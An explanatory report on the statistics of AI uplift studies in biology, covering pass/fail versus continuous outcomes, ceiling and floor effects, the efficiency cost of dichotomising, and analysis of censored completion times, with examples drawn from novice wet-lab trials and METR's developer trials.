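# Continuous Outcome Measures in Studies of AI Uplift for Expert Life Scientists

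## What is an expert uplift study, and why can pass/fail scoring fail in it?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without one. Researchers divide participants into groups, called arms, give every arm the same task and the same amount of time, and compare the results. In the simplest design, one arm uses only the internet and the other uses the internet and AI. An expert uplift study recruits trained life scientists. Because of their training, pass/fail results may be the same in both arms even when AI has changed the work a great deal.

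The largest public trial in a physical laboratory shows how such a study works, although its participants were novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as well as the web. The other 76 could use only the web, and the researchers blocked chatbots on their devices and on the network. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them across groups, so the staff who assessed a sample could not tell which group it came from.

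Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be quicker or keener than those who don't. Randomizing lets researchers attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment rather than to pre-existing differences between the groups, according to the glossary of *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The control group has internet access because protocols, textbooks and instructional videos are already online. If the control group had no help at all, researchers would credit the AI system with the benefit of information that participants could have found with a search engine.

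### Why developers and governments run them

Results on written tests created the demand for these trials. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But as METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out, nobody knew whether a novice could use the model's knowledge successfully in the lab. The answer affects what developers release and with what protections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

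Uplift in Anthropic's own trials contributed to one such decision, the stricter safety designation of Claude Opus 4 (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, outlines one of those trials. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or the same resources plus a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

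Governments have the same worry. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, one of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert, in this context, is a participant with a doctorate or professional laboratory experience in the life sciences, though each study sets its own criterion. Experts probably vary more in skill than novices, because studies set a minimum level of experience for them but no upper limit, and usually don't restrict them to one technique. For example, cloning the gene for a fluorescent protein is a harmless task that involves copying the gene into a ring of DNA that bacteria then multiply. A molecular biologist may do this every week, a structural biologist may have last done it fifteen years ago,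 and a field ecologist with a doctorate may never have done it. All three qualify as experts, but they would differ enormously in speed and in the number of mistakes they made. Studies cap the experience of novices; Hong and colleagues admitted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Novices still differ, in aptitude for example, but nearly all of them start with almost no skill. This comparison is inferred from how studies recruit, not from measurements of how much each group varies.

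AI may also help these people in different ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that the size of uplift may depend on the user's starting expertise, and that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. For example, AI might supply a skill the ecologist lacks, while saving the molecular biologist an afternoon of work.

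Wide differences between people distort results most in small groups, and experts are scarce. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of non-experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains whose organisers could invite over 7,000 people and register more than 2,000. No one can recruit virologists on that scale. Suppose a trial has twenty experts, ten of whom clone genes routinely, and splits them at random into two arms of ten. There is about an 18% chance that one arm will get seven or more of the routine cloners, and that arm will look better regardless of the AI system's effect. With 200 experts and the same proportions, a split as lopsided as 70 to 30 would almost never happen.

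### Binary and continuous outcomes

The outcome is whatever a study records about each participant's performance. A binary outcome has two values, success and failure. A continuous outcome, broadly defined, is any result that comes in degrees, such as the hours a participant needed, the money spent, the number of errors, or the score judges gave to a written plan.

In the strict sense, a continuous quantity can take any value within a range, as elapsed time or the mass of DNA in a tube can. Counts and graded scores do not meet this definition. Failed attempts come in whole numbers, and most people may have none or one. A score from 0 to 5 puts protocols in order, but the improvement from 1 to 2 need not equal the improvement from 4 to 5, so averaging such scores assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced. The distinction affects which statistical method is appropriate. Hong and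 colleagues used ordinal regression to analyse how many procedural steps each person had got through, because this method relies on the order of the steps and does not assume that they are equally far apart.

Many binary outcomes begin as continuous ones. For the first task in the novice trial, participants had to measure out small volumes of dye, and a machine recorded how far each sample was from the correct value. To pass, a participant had to stay within 5% on every sample, with equally small scatter between repeats. Someone who was 6% off therefore failed, as did someone who was 60% off. So few people passed at first that on the second day the team added a looser threshold of 10%, which was enough for participants to move on to other tasks. The number who qualified to move on therefore depended on where the team set the threshold as well as on how well participants could pipette.

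### The ceiling effect

A ceiling effect occurs when participants without AI already score so high that the measure can show little improvement. Suppose 100 biologists try to clone the fluorescent-protein gene in a trial, with 50 in each arm. In the internet-only arm, 45 succeed, or 90%. AI can raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, to 100%, which is a 1.11-fold uplift.

Even that perfect result would be hard to tell from luck. If all 50 people in the AI arm succeeded, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of successes and failures, would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.056. Chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about 5.6% of the time, which just misses the customary 5% threshold. If the AI arm also finished in two days instead of four and made half as many failed attempts, the table would still show 50 successes against 45, leaving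 out any help AI gave the 45 people who would have succeeded without it.

### The floor effect

The opposite problem is a floor effect, where participants in every arm score so low that the measure cannot show a difference. This happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would complete them, but only 5 of 76 people (6.6%) did so with the internet alone and 4 of 77 (5.2%) with LLMs. At the internet arm's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Researchers call this chance statistical power and usually aim for 80% or 90%.

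Step-by-step results for the same participants suggested a benefit that the pass/fail results did not. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the LLM arm for 21 of them. Using an ordinal model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people advance. This analysis was exploratory and those probabilities fall short of proof, so the results give reason only to suspect a modest benefit.

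Floor effects can occur with experts too, because small chances of error compound over a long procedure. An expert who gets each of twenty independent steps right 85% of the time will complete all twenty only about 4% of the time. If AI raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the full completion rate rises to 12%. With twenty experts in each arm, about one would succeed on average without AI and two or three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The average number of faulty steps per expert, however, would fall from three to two. Real steps are not independent and some errors can be repaired, but the same pattern holds for any task that fails when one part fails.

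Experts can score far below the maximum, as they did on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Zhang and colleagues give an expert baseline of 22.2% of questions correct. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. On two related tests, about human pathogens and molecular biology, the baselines were 31.0% and 32.5%. According to Hindustan Times, the virology figure comes from about three dozen experts who each took portions of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a new language model, cites a baseline of 21.1% for the virology questions that need no images.

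Some of that low score comes from the marking. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the person must pick out all the true ones. The probabilities multiply as they did for laboratory steps, so someone who judges each statement correctly four times in five would get a seven-statement question entirely right about 21% of the time. The score of 22% may therefore considerably understate what the experts know. Zhang and colleagues also scored their novice participants' answers by edit distance, the number of additions or removals needed to correct an answer, which gives credit for nearly correct answers.

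The expert baseline is an average score on written questions, so it doesn't measure performance on bench tasks or the share of experts who could finish a project. Still, it leaves plenty of room for AI to help. When SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, assessed pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model exceeded all expert human scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests. It is less certain that an expert would get that knowledge out of a model. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 27.7% on the virology test with LLMs and 5.1% without, yet on many of the benchmarks they did worse than the LLMs did on their own. The expert baseline comes from people working without AI, so it doesn't measure expert uplift.

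### What a finer measure gives up

Researchers have a good reason to record whether participants succeed. A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and what now prevents them, and anyone who works from one usually wants to know whether a particular kind of person could complete every step. Someone who completes nine steps out of ten has not produced a weapon. Pass/fail scoring measures something close to this, but it detects little when nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails. A continuous measure can detect smaller effects in the same number of people, sometimes much smaller ones, but its results are less directly related to harm. Saving a week or scoring two extra points on a rubric does not by itself mean that anyone can now do something dangerous that they couldn't do before. That conclusion requires a further argument about who the person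 is and what had been preventing them.

### The missing laboratory trial

So far there are no laboratory results from experts to score with either pass/fail or continuous outcomes. Of the 11 trials of AI uplift in biology gathered by a May 2026 literature review, only two took place in a wet laboratory, where people handle real samples, and both used novices. The expert trials all concerned work on paper or on a computer, such as planning and protocol writing. The search was broad but not systematic, so it could have missed a study.

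No public trial appears to have filled the gap by early November 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), the newest work on wet-lab uplift, re-examines transcripts from the 2025 novice trial and finds that the LLMs frequently gave incorrect advice. This makes it risky to apply the novice result to experts. Hong and colleagues argue that people with domain knowledge can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Experts might therefore have gained from the same models that misled novices, but they might also have needed the models less.

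Two other recent publications are related to this subject but don't test it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret experimental data alone, with no human arms for comparison. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) observed ten trained scientists, but they were analysing their own data on a computer, and all ten had the AI system.

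## How much sensitivity is lost when a result is cut to pass or fail?

When researchers convert scores to pass or fail, they discard the differences between people on the same side of the pass mark and so lose statistical power. Power also depends on other features of the study: it is higher with more participants and larger effects, and lower when people's results vary more or researchers require stronger evidence to call a result significant.

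If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a pass/fail analysis needs at least 57% more participants to detect a small effect than an analysis of the scores themselves. If 90% of the control arm passes, it needs almost three times as many.

### Deriving the loss

Suppose judges score biologists on cloning the gene for a fluorescent protein, with n people in each arm. The scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ in both arms, and AI raises everyone's score by d standard deviations.

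Researchers who compare the average scores can expect a difference of dσ. Chance makes that difference vary from trial to trial, with a standard error of σ√(2/n). Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a signal-to-noise ratio of d√(n/2).

Now suppose that they record only who reached a pass mark. Three symbols describe the result:

- p is the share of the control arm that passes.
- z is the matching normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the population below it. If 90% pass, z is 1.28, which means that the pass mark is 1.28 standard deviations below the control average.
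- φ(z) is the normal density, or the height of the bell curve at that point. It equals e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) and shows how crowded the scores are around the pass mark.

A small upward shift in scores changes the result only for people just below the pass mark. Their share is the area of a strip under the curve with width d and height φ(z), so the pass rate rises by about d × φ(z). The standard error of a difference between two pass rates is √(2p(1−p)/n), so the signal-to-noise ratio is d × φ(z) × √(n/2) / √(p(1−p)).

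Squaring both ratios and dividing the pass/fail one by the continuous one cancels d and n:

efficiency = φ(z)² / (p(1−p))

The squared ratio grows in proportion to the number of participants, so an efficiency of 0.5 means that the pass/fail analysis needs twice as many participants as the continuous analysis to be equally sensitive.

| Control participants who pass | z | φ(z) | Efficiency of pass/fail | Participants needed, relative to the continuous measure |
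|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.399 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.280 | 0.49 | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.175 | 0.34 | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.103 | 0.22 | 4.5 times |

Efficiency falls towards the bottom of the table because few people score close enough to an easy pass mark for AI to help them pass. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation adds about four percentage points to a pass rate of 50%, but only one point to a pass rate of 95%. The noise also shrinks between those two pass rates, but only by a little more than half.

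Very hard tasks have the same problem, since the formula gives the same efficiency at a 10% completion rate as at 90%. In the novice trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the internet arm completed the three core tasks, so efficiency would be about 0.27. This estimate makes the simplifying assumption that completing the tasks means passing a cutoff on a single, normally distributed scale of skill.

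Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, reached the same result using correlations. In one of his examples, a study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. Splitting one of the two variables at its average reduces that chance to 57%, the same as in a study of 50 people that uses the original scores. Splitting it one standard deviation from the average reduces the chance to 43%, the same as in a study of 35 people.

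Other statisticians give similar figures for the best case. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, compare a split at the median to discarding a third of the data. Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, says that dichotomising requires at least 40% more participants. The minimum depends on the shape of the distribution. For the logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails, a median split needs 33% more participants than the most efficient test.

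A coarse score loses much less information than a single pass mark. Altman and Royston note that using four or five groups can lose quite little information. For a normal distribution cut into equal groups, an analysis that spaces the groups properly has an efficiency of 0.86 with four groups and 0.90 with five. Marking protocols from 1 to 5 may therefore lose little information compared with a finer scale, if judges use all five marks.

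### A worked example

Suppose AI raises scores by half a standard deviation, and the researchers want 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Such a test can detect a difference in either direction and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none.

To compare average scores, researchers need n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people in each arm, where d is the expected difference between the arms' averages in standard deviations. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 gives an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. With d = 0.5, the formula gives 62.8, or 63 people per arm.

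If the researchers instead use a pass mark that 90% of the control arm reaches, AI raises the pass rate to 96.3%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions then requires about 255 people per arm, four times as many.

The multiple is larger than the 2.9 in the table because the table assumes a small shift. If the curve stayed as high as it is at the pass mark, a shift of half a standard deviation would add 8.8 percentage points to the pass rate. But the curve is lower further into the tail, so the rise is only 6.3 points.

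This also makes a hard pass mark better than an easy one. If only 10% of the control arm could reach the mark, AI would move people over it from a more crowded part of the curve than it would with an easy mark, and the trial would need about 150 people per arm. If half of the control arm could reach it, the trial would need about 102 per arm.

*Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (Snapinn and Jiang, 2007) gives similar figures for medical trials with 90% power. For the same half-standard-deviation effect, a comparison of averages needs 84 people per arm. A pass/fail comparison needs 133 if the pass mark is midway between the two arms' averages, 197 if it is one standard deviation higher, and 689 if it is two standard deviations higher.

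Few studies could recruit 63 experts per arm, let alone 255. With 20 per arm and the same effect, a t-test comparing the two averages has about a 34% chance of a significant result. Fisher's exact test with the 90% pass mark has about a 2% chance. This is below the 5% limit set for false alarms because the test's actual false-alarm rate falls below that limit in small samples, especially when nearly everyone passes. Neither design is adequate with 20 per arm, although testing each expert both with and without AI could reduce the number of experts needed.

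### Skewed results

Scores may resemble a bell curve, but times and costs often don't. A few people take far longer than everyone else, and their results can dominate the average. A pass/fail analysis can then be more sensitive than a simple comparison of averages.

A pass/fail measure can be more sensitive than average hours. Suppose the logarithms of completion times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so that someone one standard deviation slower than the median takes 2.7 times as long, and AI shortens everyone's time by the same small percentage. Comparing average hours is then 58% as efficient as comparing average log hours, while recording whether each person beat the median time is 64% as efficient. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the figure for average hours falls to 27%, compared with 34% for recording whether each person met a deadline that 90% of people meet.

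The remedy is to analyse the logarithms of the times, a transformation that Altman and Royston suggest exploring. Taking logarithms doesn't change the pass/fail analysis, because anyone who finishes in under ten hours also has a log time below the logarithm of ten. When the skew is milder, with a log standard deviation of 0.5, comparing the original hours is still 88% as efficient as comparing their logarithms.

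Cohen acknowledged that dichotomising can strengthen a correlation in data constructed to have extreme skew, very uneven scatter or a sharply curved relationship, such as a step. Even then, he preferred a method that uses all of the measurements and models the curve directly.

### A score with its own ceiling

Replacing a pass mark with a score doesn't help much if most people get full marks. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, a paper from December 2025, formally describes the recorded score as equal to a person's true score up to the maximum, and equal to the maximum for anyone whose true score is higher.

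The efficiency calculation extends to scores capped at full marks. Assuming true skill is normally distributed, the table below gives the efficiency of three analyses relative to an uncapped score. The first compares average scores, the second compares the proportions of participants with full marks, and the third uses a Tobit model, which treats full marks as meaning "at least this good".

| Control participants at the maximum | Average scores | Full marks or not | Tobit model |
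|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Once about 65% of the control arm has full marks, pass/fail is more efficient than comparing average scores. At 90%, even the Tobit model barely improves on pass/fail, because the scores don't record differences among participants with full marks. Researchers would need a harder task or a different outcome, such as completion time, to measure those differences.

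Effect sizes from bounded scales can also mislead. *Under my umbrella*, a November 2025 paper on rating scales, explains that scores that pile up at one end have a smaller standard deviation. The same gain in raw points therefore looks larger when researchers express it in standard deviations.

### Judges who disagree

Judges disagree, so graded scores contain random error. Cutting a noisy score to pass or fail still loses sensitivity, and Cohen called the belief that it does no harm a misconception. Random error weakens the score's relationship with other variables, and dichotomising then weakens what remains by the same factor as it would for a score without error.

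In the worked example, suppose that random disagreement makes up 40% of the variance in the scores. The continuous analysis would then need about 105 people per arm instead of 63, and the pass/fail analysis about 390 instead of 255. The continuous analysis keeps most of its advantage, because the pass/fail analysis would still need about 3.7 times as many people, compared with about 4 times without the disagreement.

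That result assumes that judges are equally reliable along the whole scale. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020), in *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, studied a scale on which they were not. The Alda score rates from 0 to 10 how well a patient with bipolar disorder has responded to lithium, and many studies count 7 or more as a response. Fifty-nine raters each scored 12 written cases, and their scores matched the consensus score more closely at the top of the scale than lower down.

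The researchers measured how much information the raters' scores gave about the consensus scores. When their model assumed enough noise, the pass/fail version was more informative than the full scale. They then simulated data to find out why. The continuous score had more power when it was equally reliable across its range, but when it was reliable at only one end, a pass/fail cut near that end had more power than either the continuous score or a cut in the middle.

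Those simulations tested whether observed scores tracked true ones and didn't compare two arms of a trial, so they support pass/fail scoring in uplift studies only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, because judges of a cloning protocol might easily agree that it omits an essential step, yet disagree about whether a workable protocol deserves 3 or 4. In that case, a pass mark set where the judges agree could be more useful than an average of their marks. Researchers can check for this pattern before the trial by having several judges grade the same protocols.

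### Help that reaches only the weakest participants

The derivation also assumed that AI helps everyone equally, which may be wrong for a group as varied as experts.

Suppose AI raises the scores of the weakest fifth of participants by one standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. The average rises by only 0.2 standard deviations. But if the pass mark is one that 90% of the control arm reaches, it falls among the people AI helped, and the pass rate rises to almost 99%. Comparing pass rates is then more sensitive than comparing averages, and needs about 104 people per arm for 80% power instead of about 314.

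The loss of sensitivity becomes a gain only if the pass mark is in the right place. If AI helped only the strongest fifth of participants, and they would have passed without it, the pass rate would not change, however large the benefit.

Snapinn and Jiang discuss a related case in which two groups have the same average but different spreads, so one has more people above the threshold. A test of pass rates has more power in this case, but the result is harder to interpret because some people may have benefited while others were harmed. They recommend plotting each group's full distribution to show where along the scale the groups differ. In a small trial, however, a real pattern can be hard to tell from chance.

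Altman and Royston say that researchers should never look at the results and then choose the pass mark that best separates the arms, because this exaggerates the difference and carries a high risk of a false positive. A trial that expects AI to help mainly weaker experts needs to set its pass mark in advance.

### When passing is what matters

The best reason to accept a loss of power is that researchers care about the pass mark itself. Clinical researchers have debated this for decades under the name of responder analysis, which classifies each patient as having responded to treatment or not. In draft guidance quoted by Snapinn and Jiang, American drug regulators endorsed the approach out of concern that a sensitive questionnaire can detect average changes too small to matter to any patient. Wason, McMenamin and Dodd (2020), in *Analysis of responder-based endpoints*, add that a proportion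 of responders is easy to interpret and that some thresholds are widely accepted for diagnosis.

However, a pass mark doesn't guarantee that a difference matters. Snapinn and Jiang point out that comparing pass rates still tests only whether the difference is zero, so even a trivial difference will be significant in a large enough trial. The size of the difference in pass rates can also mislead. Abugov, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Should responder analyses be conducted on continuous outcomes?*, show that it depends on the spread of the results and the position of the threshold as well as on the treatment's effect.

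For example, suppose two groups of biologists have normally distributed cloning times, and each group's deadline is its average time without AI. In the first group, the standard deviation is ten hours and AI saves five hours. In the second, it is one hour and AI saves thirty minutes. The share who meet the deadline rises from 50% to 69% in both groups, although AI saves the first group ten times as much time.

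A rise in the pass rate also doesn't measure how many people benefited. In the worked example, AI helped everyone by the same amount, but the pass rate rose by six percentage points because only six people in a hundred were close enough to the pass mark for that help to take them over it. It would be wrong to conclude that AI helped only those six, an error Senn warns of in medical trials.

The case for a binary outcome is much stronger when the threshold is not arbitrary. Senn accepts that "cured" and "not cured" may be the only meaningful categories for an infection, and Snapinn and Jiang make an exception for a test value that determines whether a patient is admitted to hospital. A laboratory example is whether bacteria end up carrying an intact copy of the gene. A five-day cutoff for a biologist to finish a task is usually arbitrary, unless missing it has practical consequences.

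Researchers can analyse the same result both as a score and as pass/fail, as they have with OpenAI's 2024 trial. They can also use the continuous data to estimate a pass rate. Sauzet, Ofuya and Peacock (2015), in *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed*, do this by fitting a curve to all the measurements and calculating how much of it is beyond the threshold. They illustrate the method with babies' birthweights, which averaged 184 grams less when the mother smoked. From the fitted curves, they estimated that the share of babies under 2,500 grams was 2.5 percentage points higher among smokers, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Counting the babies under the limit would have given a standard error of about 1 point, if the shares were those the curves imply.

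Many results must meet more than one condition to count as a success. A clone might need to yield enough DNA, which is a continuous measure, and have the correct sequence, which is yes or no. The augmented binary method that Wason and colleagues describe fits a single model to both parts and estimates each person's probability of success using how far the continuous result is from the threshold. In simulations, the average gain in power was equivalent to adding at least 30% more participants. In a re-analysis of an arthritis trial, the gain in precision was equivalent to increasing the number of participants by more than 50%.

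Both methods gain precision from an assumption about the shape of the distribution. That assumption is hardest to check in the tail. If nearly everyone passes, the pass mark lies in the tail, where a trial with twenty experts in each arm would have only a handful of people.

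## What does time to completion show, and how is it analysed?

Time to completion is how long a participant takes to produce a result that meets a stated standard. Like a binary outcome, it uses a pass mark, but it also records when each participant reached that mark, so it can show an improvement even when nearly everyone passes.

### When the clock starts and stops

Researchers have to choose when timing starts and stops, and their choice can change the result. In a cloning task, timing could start when participants read the instructions or when they first pick up a pipette. Much of the time AI saves may be in planning, and the later start would leave that out. Timing could stop when participants believe the clone is correct or when sequencing confirms it, a day or more later.

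Research on software shows how much the end point matters. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* covers a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, who found that developers produced about 30% more code with AI. However, average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and the researchers found no significant increase in completed software. Measuring time only until developers submitted their code would have missed the extra three and a half days of review.

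Time to completion can be measured in working hours, which include only the time a participant spends on the task, or in calendar days, which also include nights, incubations and waits for deliveries or sequencing results. Working hours are a better measure of how much labour AI saves, while calendar days better show how soon the result arrives.

Calendar time is hard to interpret when people do several tasks at once. A biologist who starts a second experiment while the first incubates may finish each one later than if it were their only experiment, but finish both sooner than if they did them one after the other. For this reason, Hong and colleagues treated completion times in the novice trial as a proxy for overall efficiency. In that trial, the LLM arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

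### The time that biology takes

Advice can't much shorten the time bacteria need to grow, which limits how far it can reduce time to completion. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten novices attempted a routine task with bacteria. The researchers told them to expect the task to take about three days. The first two days generally ended with an overnight incubation, so even perfect advice could not have helped anyone finish in an afternoon.

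This minimum duration makes time savings look small when researchers measure elapsed time. Suppose a cloning task involves 12 hours of work and 60 hours of waiting. If AI halves the work, the total falls from 72 hours to 66, a saving of about 8%. Researchers who recorded only the working hours would report a saving of 50%.

AI can save far more calendar time by preventing failures than by speeding up the work. Suppose each attempt takes three days and succeeds half the time. People who keep trying will need two attempts on average, or six days. If AI raises the success rate to three in four, the average falls to 1.33 attempts, or four days, even though each attempt still takes three days. Recording the number of attempts separately lets researchers distinguish this saving from quicker work.

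Using AI also takes time. In the Los Alamos pilot, users reported that the model's answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed the experiment.

### People who don't finish

Some participants will still be working when a study ends. Their completion times are censored, meaning researchers know only that each is longer than the time observed. Researchers who drop these participants and average the rest can get the direction of AI's effect wrong.

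This invented example has six biologists in each arm and a limit of 40 working hours. For simplicity, the two arms contain equally skilled people, listed from fastest to slowest.

| Biologist | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 10 | 9 |
| 2nd | 14 | 13 |
| 3rd | 18 | 16 |
| 4th | 26 | 22 |
| 5th | Unfinished at 40 | 28 |
| Slowest | Unfinished at 40 | 32 |

AI makes people at every level of skill faster. But the average time of those who finish is 17 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, because two slow people finish only with AI. This average can therefore make AI look worse as it helps more slow participants finish.

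A similar problem affects a well-known measure of AI progress. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In a pseudonymous blog post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR bases the human times on successful attempts only. In the post's reanalysis, accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. It changed the rate at which horizons doubled by less than 10%, so the omission affected the horizons themselves much more than their trend.

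### Ways to analyse censored times

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and the standard methods come from their field. A survival curve shows the share of participants who have not yet finished at each point in time. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates it as

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all finishing times up to t

where n is the number of people still working just before a finishing time and d is the number who finish at that time. Without AI, one of six people finishes at 10 hours, leaving 5/6. One of the remaining five finishes at 14 hours, leaving 5/6 × 4/5, or 4/6. A person who withdraws at 12 hours counts towards n until then and not afterwards, so the method uses the information that this person worked for 12 hours without finishing.

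Researchers can summarise the difference between two curves in several ways. The table applies three of them to the invented data and also shows the misleading average.

| Analysis | Without AI | With AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of finishers only | 17.0 hours | 20.0 hours | 3 hours slower |
| Restricted mean time, up to 40 hours | 24.7 hours | 20.0 hours | 4.7 hours faster |
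| Geometric mean, from log-time regression | 24.0 hours | 18.2 hours | 24% less time |
| Hazard ratio | | | 1.8 |

With only six people per arm, none of these differences would be statistically significant. They do show how the methods differ.

**Restricted mean time** is the average time spent on the task up to a fixed limit, and equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. If nobody withdraws early, researchers can calculate it by averaging everyone's times, using the 40-hour limit for anyone who didn't finish. The average is easy to understand, but it depends on the limit. With a limit of 20 hours, the saving in the example falls from 4.7 hours to 40 minutes, because most of the benefit comes after that point. As with a pass mark, researchers should choose the limit before they see the data.

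**Log-time regression** estimates a ratio of geometric means. A geometric mean is the average of the logarithms converted back into hours, which limits the influence of very slow people. The model is

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × difficulty + random variation

where AI is 1 for people who have it and 0 for people who don't. The ratio of the two geometric means is e^b, so a ratio of 0.76 means that AI cuts the time by 24%. A version for censored data uses the assumed shape of the distribution to estimate how long the unfinished participants would have taken. The example assumes that log times are normally distributed with the same spread in both arms, and it leaves out difficulty because everyone has the same task.

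**The hazard ratio** compares the finishing rates, with and without AI, of people who are still working. A ratio of 1.8 means that, at any moment, someone still working with AI is 1.8 times as likely to finish in the next short interval as someone still working without it. It doesn't mean that AI makes people 1.8 times as fast, and in the example the geometric mean time without AI is only 1.3 times the geometric mean with it. Using a single hazard ratio also means assuming that AI's relative advantage stays constant, which is doubtful if AI mostly prevents failures that appear after an incubation.

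For expert laboratory trials, log-time regression probably suits working hours best, because a percentage saving makes sense when no large part of the time is fixed. Restricted mean time is safer for calendar days, because it makes no assumption about how the times are distributed above the biological minimum.

All of these methods assume that people who withdraw early would have taken about as long as similar people who stayed. If biologists leave because they are frustrated at working without AI, the assumption fails and the methods can't correct for this.

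Large differences in how long people take can make a real time saving hard to detect. If log times have a standard deviation of 0.5, a trial needs about 79 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% time saving, even if everybody finishes.

### Speed and quality

People who can stop whenever they are satisfied may finish sooner by doing worse work, so a time saving means little unless someone can use the result. *Human researchers are superior to large language models* gives an extreme case, in which LLMs worked alone on parts of a medical systematic review. Human researchers spent about 30 hours on the last of three tasks. Six models each took about five minutes, but the evaluators rated four of the results bad and two average.

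AI can shorten the time to submission but lengthen the total time if more of the work needs correction. Suppose biologists write a cloning plan in eight hours without AI, and one plan in ten needs five more hours of correction. With AI they write it in six hours, but six plans in ten need the same correction. AI cuts the time to submission by 25%, but the average time to a usable plan rises from 8.5 hours to 9.

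The remedy is to hold every participant to the same standard and measure how long each takes to meet it. In a cloning trial, the clock would keep running after a failed sample and stop only when an assessor who doesn't know which arm of the trial the participant is in confirms that the sequence is correct and there is enough DNA.

Researchers can also record quality throughout a task and compare how long each group takes to reach the same level. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had AI, the pilot measured the advantage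 of one model over the other, not uplift over working without AI.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-documented use of time to completion as a measure with experts comes from software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

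The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

Because the tasks were defined before randomisation, developers couldn't appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces. The projects also had demanding reviewers, and developers reported their working time both before review and while making the changes reviewers asked for, so the measured time included time spent fixing poor code. The researchers found that the submitted work was of similar quality in both conditions.

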